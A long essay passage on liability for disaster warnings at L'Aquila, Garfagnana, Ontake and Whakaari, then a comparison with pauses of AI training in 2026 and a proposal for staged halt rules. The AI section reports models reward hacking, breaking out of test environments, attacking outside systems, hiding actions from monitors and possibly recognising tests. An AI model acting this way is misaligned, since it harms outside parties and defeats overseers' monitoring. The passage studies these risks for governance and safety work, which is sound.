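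Her last point applies most directly to Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting and attended the press conference afterwards with De Bernardinis. An expert who hears an official misstate the science, or learns of it soon afterwards, can correct it in a sentence. It is fair to criticize an expert who doesn't, even if the failure may not be a crime.

### The case for prosecuting and the case against

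The case for prosecution starts with the experts' job, which was to advise on risk. Risk depends on how many people live in weak buildings as well as on the chance of an earthquake. L'Aquila had many fragile old buildings, and prosecutors argued that the experts had not properly considered them. *Opening Editorial*, published in a journal of risk regulation, rejects the popular description of the case as "science on trial". Officials had used the authority of science to calm people, and the victims' families had good reason to ask who had approved the message.

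The cost-benefit study's finding that evacuating the city was probably not worthwhile did not excuse the defendants' reassurance. Families who went outside after a tremor were already taking an easy precaution, and the authorities only had to avoid discouraging it, not order an evacuation. They could have said that a damaging earthquake was unlikely but somewhat more likely than usual, and that people in old buildings who normally went outside after a tremor should continue to do so.

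The strongest arguments against the prosecution concern the six experts. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues argue in *The l'Aquila trial* that the trial judge misused scientific results by treating them as a way to predict a large earthquake. They add that the reassuring message came from neither the meeting nor the official reports of Italy's geophysics institute, INGV, and that the media strongly influenced how people saw the risk. These researchers were not neutral, because several worked at INGV, whose former president and former earthquake centre head were among the defendants. But the timing of the interview supports their account of where the reassuring message came from.

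A criminal trial is also a poor way to find out why a warning system failed. Defendants have reason to say as little as possible, and the court has to decide whether individuals are guilty. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* examines the trial documents and concludes that Italy's whole system for managing disaster risk was inadequate. Convicting one deputy does little to fix that system and doesn't make any building stronger.

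At first, the criminal case also decided most compensation claims. The 2012 verdict awarded the victims' families several million euros, according to *The L'Aquila trial* (Amato, Cocco and colleagues, 2013). The acquittals removed the basis for claims against the six experts, and the Supreme Court rejected the families' appeals in 2015, as INGV reported. Separate civil suits continued for years. In 2024 an appeal court in L'Aquila rejected claims against the government by the families of seven students, and called the students' decision to stay indoors incautious. That judgement was harsh, because a senior official had said there was no danger.

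### Publishing the probability before anyone asks

About a month after the earthquake, the Italian government set up an international commission on earthquake forecasting. Bertolaso appointed its ten members, including Warner Marzocchi, co-author of the Vesuvius threshold. The commission published its conclusions in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011).

The commission found no reliable way to predict a particular large earthquake. Scientists can estimate how the probability changes from day to day, but even after a large increase it usually stays below 1% per day. The commission advised publishing these estimates regularly, including when nothing unusual is happening. It also recommended comparing costs and benefits to decide in advance what probability should trigger each alert level, and basing the wording of messages on research into how people understand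 risk.

Regular publication would have helped in L'Aquila. Residents would have had an official source to compare with Giuliani's predictions. The experts would not have needed a special meeting, which people could interpret as a sign of danger or an attempt to calm them. De Bernardinis would have found it harder to say there was no danger if that morning's figure showed it had increased.

But a published number can mislead people too. Many residents would have found the standard models' 0.01% a day as reassuring as the interview. An agency would have to publish the normal level alongside the number, explain which precautions are easy enough to take anyway, and state how uncertain the number is, since the L'Aquila models disagreed widely.

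*Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024) reviews the systems that countries have built since then to produce such forecasts. Italy developed one, originally to inform the Civil Protection Department and not the public. A forecast that goes only to officials helps them make decisions, but it doesn't give residents the figure they lacked in 2009 to check an official's statement against.

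### Does the fear of prosecution produce false alarms?

Many scientists feared that the convictions would stop experts from giving honest advice. Others expected experts to exaggerate every danger to protect themselves, and within months this seemed to be happening.

On 25 January 2013 an earthquake of magnitude 4.9 shook Garfagnana, a mountain valley in Tuscany (Earthquake Track, *4.9 magnitude earthquake 3 km from Castiglione di Garfagnana, Tuscany, Italy*, 2013). Smaller shocks followed, and on the evening of 31 January INGV warned that strong ones might come. At nine o'clock the Civil Protection Department passed a warning to the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana, who used Twitter to advise people to sleep away from home and then evacuated the historic centre. The mayor of nearby Barga invited people in tall or weak buildings to leave. Barga News, which gives these times, reports that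 instruments recorded no tremors overnight.

Thousands of people spent the night outdoors or in their cars, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. Franco Gabrielli, who had succeeded Bertolaso, blamed the verdict and called the alarm its "poisoned fruit", according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* His spokeswoman said that scientists who thought a risk was between zero and 40% would now report 40%. She thought the trial had caused this regardless of the verdict, so later acquittals might not reverse it.

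Their explanation is plausible, but they led an agency whose former deputy head had just been convicted. The Garfagnana alert is also weak evidence for their explanation, because the same valley had a similar alert on 23 January 1985, long before the trial. A warning on national television sent people out of their homes, and no earthquake followed. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) recalls that critics then accused the civil protection authorities of causing unnecessary alarm. After 309 deaths in L'Aquila, officials might have become more cautious even without a trial.

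To test the claim properly, researchers would have to compare how often officials issued warnings for similar swarms before and after 2012, and separate the effect of the trial from that of the earthquake.

The night outdoors may not have been excessive. Suppose a strong earthquake would kill 1 in 100 people in the weakest buildings. By the L'Aquila threshold of a 1 in 20,000 daily chance of death, leaving those buildings is worthwhile when the chance of such an earthquake that day is at least 0.5%. A mayor told only that strong shocks "might" come cannot make that comparison. Barga's focus on vulnerable buildings was easier to defend than advising a whole town to sleep elsewhere.

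The next day, the civil protection authorities stressed that the mayors had decided to evacuate. That was formally true, but a mayor has little real choice when a warning arrives at nine in the evening, three months after seven people were sentenced to prison for reassuring the public. Liability can shift a decision to whoever is least able to judge the evidence.

### Ontake: an alert level that stayed at 1

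In Japan, the families of people killed at Mount Ontake tried to hold the weather agency responsible for not issuing a warning. The volcano erupted just before noon on 27 September 2014, when many hikers were near the summit, leaving 58 people dead and 5 missing. The alert was at level 1, the lowest of five. Level 2 would have closed the area around the crater.

The agency's criteria for level 2 included at least 50 volcanic earthquakes in a day. There were 52 on 10 September and 85 on 11 September. But according to a note below the criteria, they were a guide, and staff were to consider other observations too. The staff did so and left the alert at level 1.

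In January 2017, five victims' families sued over deaths on Mt. Ontake, in a kind of case The Japan Times (2017) described as rare in Japan. The group later grew to 32 plaintiffs, who claimed ¥376 million from the national government and Nagano Prefecture, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*. In July 2022 the lower court found that agency staff had breached their duty of care, but that the families had not proved the breach caused the deaths. In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court overturned the finding of a breach and rejected the claim.

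In its judgment, available from Courts of Japan, the High Court said that leaving the alert at level 1 would be unlawful only if the decision was markedly unreasonable. It could be so if staff ignored important evidence, gave too much weight to irrelevant matters or seriously misjudged what they had considered. The court would not decide the case on the number of minutes they spent discussing the evidence alone.

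By that standard, the agency had a fairly good defence. Ontake had more than 50 earthquakes a day in 1988 and 1992 without erupting. Before the 2007 eruption, the daily count reached 164, and tremor, a continuous ground vibration, appeared well in advance. In 2014, staff recorded no tremor until the day of the eruption.

Two days before the eruption, an expert pointed out the mountain might be swelling. Two measuring stations had moved 7 millimetres away from the summit. But the station nearest the summit had moved only 2 millimetres, and not outwards. One of the first two had also moved 6 millimetres in the same direction a year earlier. Staff decided the movement could be noise. Japan's mapping agency reviewed the data after the eruption and still could not confirm any swelling.

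The agency had also emailed outside experts on 17 September to say it did not plan to raise the alert unless something changed, and nobody objected. One professor later testified that the message had made him uneasy but that he lacked the knowledge to argue against it. The court took his testimony as evidence that volcanologists did not generally expect an eruption. The testimony also shows how easily an agency can mistake silence for agreement. Asking each expert for a private estimate would help prevent that mistake.

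The decision may have been lawful but still poor. The court mentions three earlier periods with at least 50 earthquakes a day, one of which was followed by a very small eruption in 2007. Three cases are far too few to estimate the risk reliably. But closing the area around a crater for a few weeks does little harm compared with dozens of deaths, so even a few per cent chance of a deadly eruption could justify it. The High Court also said the number of people on the mountain should hardly affect the alert level. That makes sense if the level only describes the volcano, but level 2 also closes the crater area, and a closure protects more people when more are there.

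The case ended in January 2026, when the families lost at the Supreme Court, according to Jiji Press's *御嶽山噴火１２年で追悼式＝気象庁長官が１１年ぶり参列*. By then the agency had removed the note that gave staff discretion, so they must now raise the alert to level 2 when any one of the criteria is met. The families argued that this change showed what the old rule had meant. The court disagreed, because the agency had based the change on knowledge gained from the disaster. The ruling was sensible, since agencies would be reluctant to improve their rules if each improvement were treated as an admission of fault.

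A seismometer that Nagano Prefecture had installed on the summit was also broken when Ontake erupted. The court held that the prefecture had no legal duty to hikers to keep it working, so the families had no remedy for this failure, even though it was much easier to prevent than a misjudgement about 52 earthquakes.

Japanese courts took preparation more seriously after the 2011 tsunami, which drowned 74 children from Okawa Elementary School. Teachers had kept them on the school grounds instead of leading them to higher ground. The parents of 23 of the children won US$13.7 million from two local governments, and the Supreme Court left the award in place, AFP reported. In 2018 the Sendai High Court had based liability largely on the lack of a proper evacuation plan before the disaster. Even officials who can reasonably claim that they did not foresee a particular tsunami have had time to write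 a plan.

### Whakaari: a warning without a decision

GNS Science, which monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, raised the alert level at Whakaari (White Island) from 1 to 2 three weeks before the eruption of 9 December 2019. Level 2 means moderate to heightened unrest and is the highest level before an eruption. But New Zealand's alert levels do not close a volcano to visitors, so tour companies continued to take people to the crater. The eruption killed 22 of the 47 people on the island and seriously injured the other 25.

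WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the tour companies, the island's owners and two public bodies. The trial judge convicted Whakaari Management, which licensed the tours, of failing in its duty as a business that managed or controlled a workplace. The judge fined it NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million to the victims.

The High Court of New Zealand overturned that conviction on 27 February 2025 (*Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, 2025). The court found that the company granted access to the island but could not direct the tours from day to day, so it did not control the workplace in the sense the law required. Even if it had, it could reasonably have relied on the regional emergency management body to assess the danger. That body was responsible for informing the public and deciding whether to restrict access, and government agencies, including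 WorkSafe itself, had considered these arrangements adequate.

The court also refused to treat the company's safety requirements for tour operators as grounds for liability. Otherwise, a landowner could avoid liability by imposing no safety conditions. Ontake's revised criteria raise the same problem, since people will take fewer precautions if a court later uses those precautions against them.

But the judge also found that a proper risk assessment would have reduced the danger. It would have shown the company that the risk of an eruption was rising, which could have affected its decision to keep allowing tours. Yet the company could reasonably leave that assessment to someone else. If everyone involved can reasonably do the same, a volcano can be at a raised alert level for three weeks without anyone deliberately deciding to continue the tours.

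Akoorie reported for Radio New Zealand that the convictions of six other organisations remained and that WorkSafe said it was considering an appeal. GNS Science, one of the six, had pleaded guilty to a charge about the safety of helicopter pilots who flew its staff to the island, and its fine was small. Because it was not convicted for misjudging the volcano, the case gives scientists little reason to fear punishment for an honest forecast, though it does show that an adviser still has ordinary duties to the people who work for it.

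### What a fair rule would judge

A fair rule would start with what each person knew and what their job was when they acted. Scientists should answer for whether they examined the important evidence, gave a probability that the evidence supported and explained how uncertain it was. The official who speaks to the public should answer for whether the message matched the scientists' advice. Whoever has the power to close an area should record a decision whenever the alert level rises, even if they decide to keep the area open.

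This rule would largely support the final outcome at L'Aquila. The experts' conclusion that a large earthquake was unlikely was defensible, but De Bernardinis told people there was no danger and gave a false reason. Under the rule, the experts would also deserve criticism for not correcting him, and so would Bertolaso for calling a scientific meeting to deliver a message he had already chosen. Neither failure requires a prison sentence. A public inquiry or dismissal might be enough, with criminal charges reserved for people who knowingly mislead the public or ignore an obvious danger.

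Reviewers can judge the process only if someone recorded it before the outcome. The participants in the L'Aquila meeting signed the official minutes after the earthquake, so the minutes were harder to trust as a record of what people had said before it. A dated note of the evidence, the probability and any disagreement would take little time to write, and it would help reviewers tell careful advisers from careless ones whether or not the disaster came.

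Judging only the process also has a weakness, because an agency can hold every required meeting and still be consistently wrong. A test as lenient as "markedly unreasonable" will seldom detect this. Outcomes are still useful evidence when there are many decisions to assess. If an adviser puts the chance of an event at 1% on 200 separate occasions, about two events should follow. If ten do, the estimates are almost certainly too low, even if each one looked reasonable at the time.

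Reviews should therefore cover false alarms and uneventful periods as well as disasters. Courts mainly see cases where people died, so they rarely hear about equally careless reassurances that happened to do no harm. If officials know that reviews will also cover unnecessary evacuations, they have less reason to protect themselves by warning all the time.

Victims' families also need help whether or not an official was at fault. In L'Aquila and at Ontake, they had to prove both negligence and its effect on a particular death, and most failed after years in court. A government could compensate families for disaster deaths without requiring proof of blame. They could still press for the truth about a bad decision, but their income would not depend on a conviction.

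## How AI training differs from a volcano or an outbreak

After a halt to AI training, nobody may ever find out whether the danger was real, whereas the courts that examined L'Aquila and Ontake knew that a disaster had happened. This is one of several reasons to doubt that lessons from volcanoes and epidemics apply to AI. There is also some direct evidence from AI development, because in 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), repeatedly paused parts of their work over safety concerns.

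### No record of past catastrophes

Volcanologists can compare past alerts with eruptions, but nobody can compare AI warning signs with catastrophes, because no AI catastrophe has happened. A long series of safe training runs doesn't prove that the risk is low. If each run carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, developers would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without one. Earlier runs also produced weaker models, so their safety is weak evidence that the next run will be safe.

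But AI developers can run experiments that volcanologists can't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the assigned task. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, it tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy the program grading it. Neither the original model nor several released ones behaved as badly.

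The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can be an early warning sign, because the researchers induced the cheating on purpose and dangerous behaviour followed. However, another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often cheating would lead to serious harm in the real world.

Developers can also count smaller failures. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the task sets in use for problems such as reward hacking. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. With enough such cases, a company could estimate how often its monitors and reviewers are wrong, but it would still have to guess how well small failures predict a large one.

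### The developer supplies the evidence

Unlike a volcano observatory, which doesn't lose money when people leave the area, an AI developer pays for any halt. It also runs most of the tests on its unfinished models and decides what to publish. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A developer therefore has a reason to interpret an ambiguous sign as harmless, or to decide too soon that a problem is fixed.

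Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they report outbreaks. But foreign doctors and laboratories can detect an epidemic for themselves when a patient crosses a border, whereas few outsiders can examine an unfinished AI model.

Outside reviewers reduce the problem. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given outside evaluators the full "employee-like access"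 they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. After its models gained access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour. The admission is believable because Anthropic had little to gain from it.

An AI model might behave differently in a test, whereas a volcano doesn't change its behavior because someone has put a seismometer on it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. Before the incidents at Anthropic, testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated. When the models later saw evidence of the real internet, they may have explained it away, according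 to the company's preliminary investigation.

Good test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra, the company's next model, never did. Astra may be better behaved, since OpenAI had trained it to respect restrictions, or it may have recognised the test. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

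Unlike seismologists, who can't rerun the week before the L'Aquila earthquake with one detail changed, AI researchers can change details of a test and run it again. They can also examine the model's internal activity while it works. Anthropic is trying both methods.

### A halt stops the hazard itself

Unlike an evacuation, a training halt can prevent the event that would have shown whether the warning was right. Neither supporters who say the halt averted a disaster nor critics who say it wasted time can then prove their case.

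Developers don't have to lose all the evidence, though, because they save copies of a model during training. When Anthropic saw the notes to the reviewer and other signs of reward hacking, it went back three days and resumed from a copy that had not yet learned the behaviour. A company could also isolate the suspicious version and continue testing it. That might reveal whether the model was already dangerous, but not what it would have become after another month of training.

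A training halt may also be too narrow. After agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. A halt to training alone would have left those models running.

### Rivals may gain

If one AI company halts training, a less careful rival may be the first to build a dangerous model, whereas evacuating one town doesn't make an eruption more likely in the next. According to a proposal for a joint pause, summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, a laboratory halting alone would fall behind without making the world safer, so laboratories in several countries should stop together, with some way to verify that they have.

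*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would take up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. Delaying a release can also shrink a lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev.

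Despite this competition, both companies paused in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at their rivals, in which models from Google and Meta got into other organisations' systems during tests. Companies that have all seen the same kind of failure may find it easier to agree on a joint halt.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants it to slow down instead, and argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks it probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause American AI research as soon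 as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. A company can repair its security in a few weeks without losing its lead. If making AI reliably follow human intentions takes years, only a joint halt would provide enough time. The pauses of 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because companies used them mainly to improve security and monitoring.

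The cost-loss rule also favours a joint halt over a halt by one company. A joint halt would prevent more of the danger and leave each participant less far behind its competitors, so a lower probability of catastrophe would justify it.

### Faster to start and easier to lift

Evacuating everyone at Campi Flegrei could take 72 hours, but a developer can stop a training run much faster. Under a procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026, its monitoring system alerts staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. At Ontake, by contrast, staff who were uncertain could leave the alert at level 1.

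That speed helps only if someone notices the warning sign. Hugging Face detected the July attack about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own agents, according to KTVU. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

A halt is also easier to reverse than an evacuation. Evacuated farmers may lose their herds, but a developer can resume training from a saved copy of the model. Since a short halt displaces nobody and costs far less than emptying a city, it may be worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger. The losses grow as the halt continues, however, because customers leave and rivals catch up.

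Restarting isn't instant either. After the July attack, OpenAI's staff went through research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. A company can also be tempted to restart too soon because restarting is easy, especially if the delay is costing it money. The Pinatubo scale had fixed waiting periods to prevent an early return, but most of the 2026 pauses had no announced minimum length.

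### The pauses of 2026

In each of these cases, the company itself decided to pause and set the conditions for resuming. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text and other data.

| Pause | Sign | What stopped | How long | What lifted it |
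|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | New security and safety requirements |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Work on Astra without the stricter security controls | Varied by activity | Meeting the stricter controls |
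| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A search for weaknesses, followed by repairs |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No stated end date | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Models had gained access to real systems during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Tests resumed by 31 August; training paused for several weeks, some for longer | New monitoring, isolation and rules for testers |
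| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | The company's own judgement of its progress |

Companies usually acted after a model had already done something unauthorised. In volcanology, this would be like waiting for a small eruption before acting. The main exceptions involved the test results for Astra, the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay in November.

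OpenAI eased its pause on training in stages in August. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

The September pause was wider and shorter. It covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had asked teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading its monitors. The test led to useful repairs, but OpenAI designed it, ran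 it on its own systems and decided when the results were good enough.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a release rather than training. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it may not prevent the model from causing harm inside the company or escaping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that models now need one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

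Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to check because, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can verify when training resumes. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident. The company would extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

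There is some independent reason to believe that the delay was real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a filing to investors on 26 October, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble. The company postponed a future model but kept selling current ones, and on 9 November it launched new versions of two of its leading models.

### Prior rules and improvised pauses

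OpenAI's pause of 7 August is the only one that clearly followed a rule set beforehand. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out how it will respond as models become more dangerous. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says staff concluded they could not rule this out for Astra, so the company paused any work on the model that lacked stricter security.

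On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. By acting on "cannot rule out", it had gained more than three weeks to improve its safeguards before it was sure. The finding confirmed the warning about Astra's abilities, but nobody can say whether a disaster would have followed without the pause. The rule was narrower than a training halt, because work that met the new security requirements could continue.

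OpenAI had to improvise much of its response to the Hugging Face attack. It said that Astra was not involved and that it had rated earlier models below Critical. On 18 August it acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework, and described the 30-minute procedure. That procedure covered suspicious activities, so OpenAI also appears to have improvised the wider pause on 20 September, when it halted training across its most advanced models.

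The rules then expanded again. On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. By late October, the company was using such documents to decide whether training could proceed. Officials also revised the alert systems at Pinatubo and Ontake after events there, but a company that writes a rule during its own pause can fit the conditions to what it already plans to do.

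Anthropic once pledged to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its later pauses were therefore voluntary. They show that a company may stop for several weeks without a binding promise. But a promise matters most when a company would rather continue, and Anthropic dropped its own before facing that situation.

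Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise this in time, and the promise isn't tied to any particular test result or incident. The public record isn't enough to tell whether Mowshowitz is right, because it includes the pauses that companies announced but not every warning sign they saw and decided to ignore.

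Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. A law could apply the same delay to all AI companies. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His company dropped a similar pledge in February.

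## Writing a staged rule for halting AI training

Anthropic could drop its pledge because nobody else had the power to enforce it. The White House accord that six American AI companies signed in September 2026 has the same weakness. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly. The article was written by a former US government negotiator, whose security agreements with companies were legally required to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A rule for halting AI training would need to pass the same test, and would have to state who must stop what, after which sign, and for how long.

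### What existing proposals use as a trigger

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of calculations a training run may use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Countries would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. If monitoring then revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", an international technical body could order a pause.

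*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also uses computing power as the trigger. It argues that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas regulators can measure computing power early. Because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, an expert panel would regularly revise the limit.

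A computing limit applies whether or not anyone has seen a warning sign, so it is more like a ban on building houses near a crater than an eruption alert. Such a limit makes sense if the danger is always high enough to justify a halt. Anyone who thinks the danger is normally lower needs a rule that depends on evidence.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect governments to cooperate only after an AI crisis. They recommend drafting treaties and "red lines" beforehand so that governments can adopt them quickly. Negotiators did this with an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, drafting it years before governments agreed to it in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best. Its obvious drawback is that a rule adopted only after a crisis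 comes too late to prevent that crisis.

| Proposal | What triggers a halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Measured abilities or computing power, depending on the plan | Governments |
| Scher and colleagues | Computing power, plus worrying behaviour in smaller runs | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Computing power | Regulators, advised by an expert panel |
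| Wilkinson and colleagues | A crisis or a crossed red line | Governments, using emergency powers and advice from AI safety institutes |

Barnett and colleagues, also at MIRI, compare five plans. One of them, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then monitor computing power worldwide. The researchers call their ideas preliminary.

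A newer proposal does not use a warning sign as a trigger. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that governments stop the production of chips that can train advanced models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, argues that such a pause could last a decade or more, partly because a single Dutch firm supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines. But companies already own huge numbers of training chips, which governments would phase out only gradually, so the plan could sustain a long halt but couldn't immediately stop a suspicious training run.

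### Which signs should count

An authority needs to agree on a list of warning signs before any of them appears. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests several, including a rapid increase in the AI research that AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. When the signs suggest that a dangerous ability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before a model acquires that ability.

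Words such as "rapid" and "unusual" would cause the same arguments as "slight" and "moderate" on a volcano alert scale, so each warning sign needs a number or a clear description. But a fixed list can miss a new kind of danger, so an AI rule could combine a short list of signs with a broader category for other dangers, as the International Health Regulations do for diseases.

Developers would always have to report a model that gained unauthorised access to an outside system, tried to deceive or disable its monitoring, or scored above a stated level in tests of hacking or biological weapons knowledge. Other worrying behaviour would lead only to notification and closer monitoring, unless the authority temporarily added it to the list.

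A developer that hardly tests its models will find few warning signs, just as Alaska's observatory forecast few eruptions at volcanoes without seismometers. To avoid rewarding carelessness, the rule should require the same tests for every large training run. A computing limit is most useful here, because it can determine which runs the rule covers without also determining when they must stop.

The authority would also need to learn how reliable each sign is. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body that would set containment standards and publish serious safety incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Those published incidents could supply some of the missing evidence, but only if the body also published the runs where a sign appeared and nothing harmful followed, and the total number of runs that developers had tested.

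### Who should confirm a sign

In Guadeloupe, one mistaken report of volcanic glass influenced officials for more than five weeks. An AI authority could avoid a similar mistake by having two independent teams repeat the test on a saved copy of the model, without seeing each other's results. The developer would have to preserve that copy and its records as soon as it noticed the warning sign. Each evaluator would then privately estimate the probability of danger, and the authority would publish the range of estimates.

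Access is the main obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. American companies also want to protect their secrets. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine code and data under supervision at the training site, but not remove any of it. This reduces the risk of theft, though an inspector could still remember a valuable technique.

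### Three stages, with an illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and an authority can take three measures, each added to the one before. The cost-loss rule gives a threshold for each measure.

| Measure | Added cost | Added loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and closer monitoring | 1 | 100 (10%) | 1/100 = 1% |
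| Freezing the flagged run | 20 | 400 (40%) | 20/400 = 5% |
| General halt | 150 | 400 (40%) | 150/400 = 37.5% |

The warning sign is a model manipulating its safety tests. As in the earlier example, the sign appears in 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones, and 2% of all runs are dangerous. When it appears, the run has a 14% chance of being dangerous. That justifies monitoring and a freeze, which prevents an average loss of 56 units but causes a loss of 20. A general halt would prevent another 56 but cause a loss of 150.

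Suppose the same model has also tried to break out of its test environment. If escape attempts are as good a sign of danger as test manipulation, and independent of it, the chance of danger rises to about 57%. A general halt would then avert about 227 units of loss on average and cause 150, so it is worthwhile.

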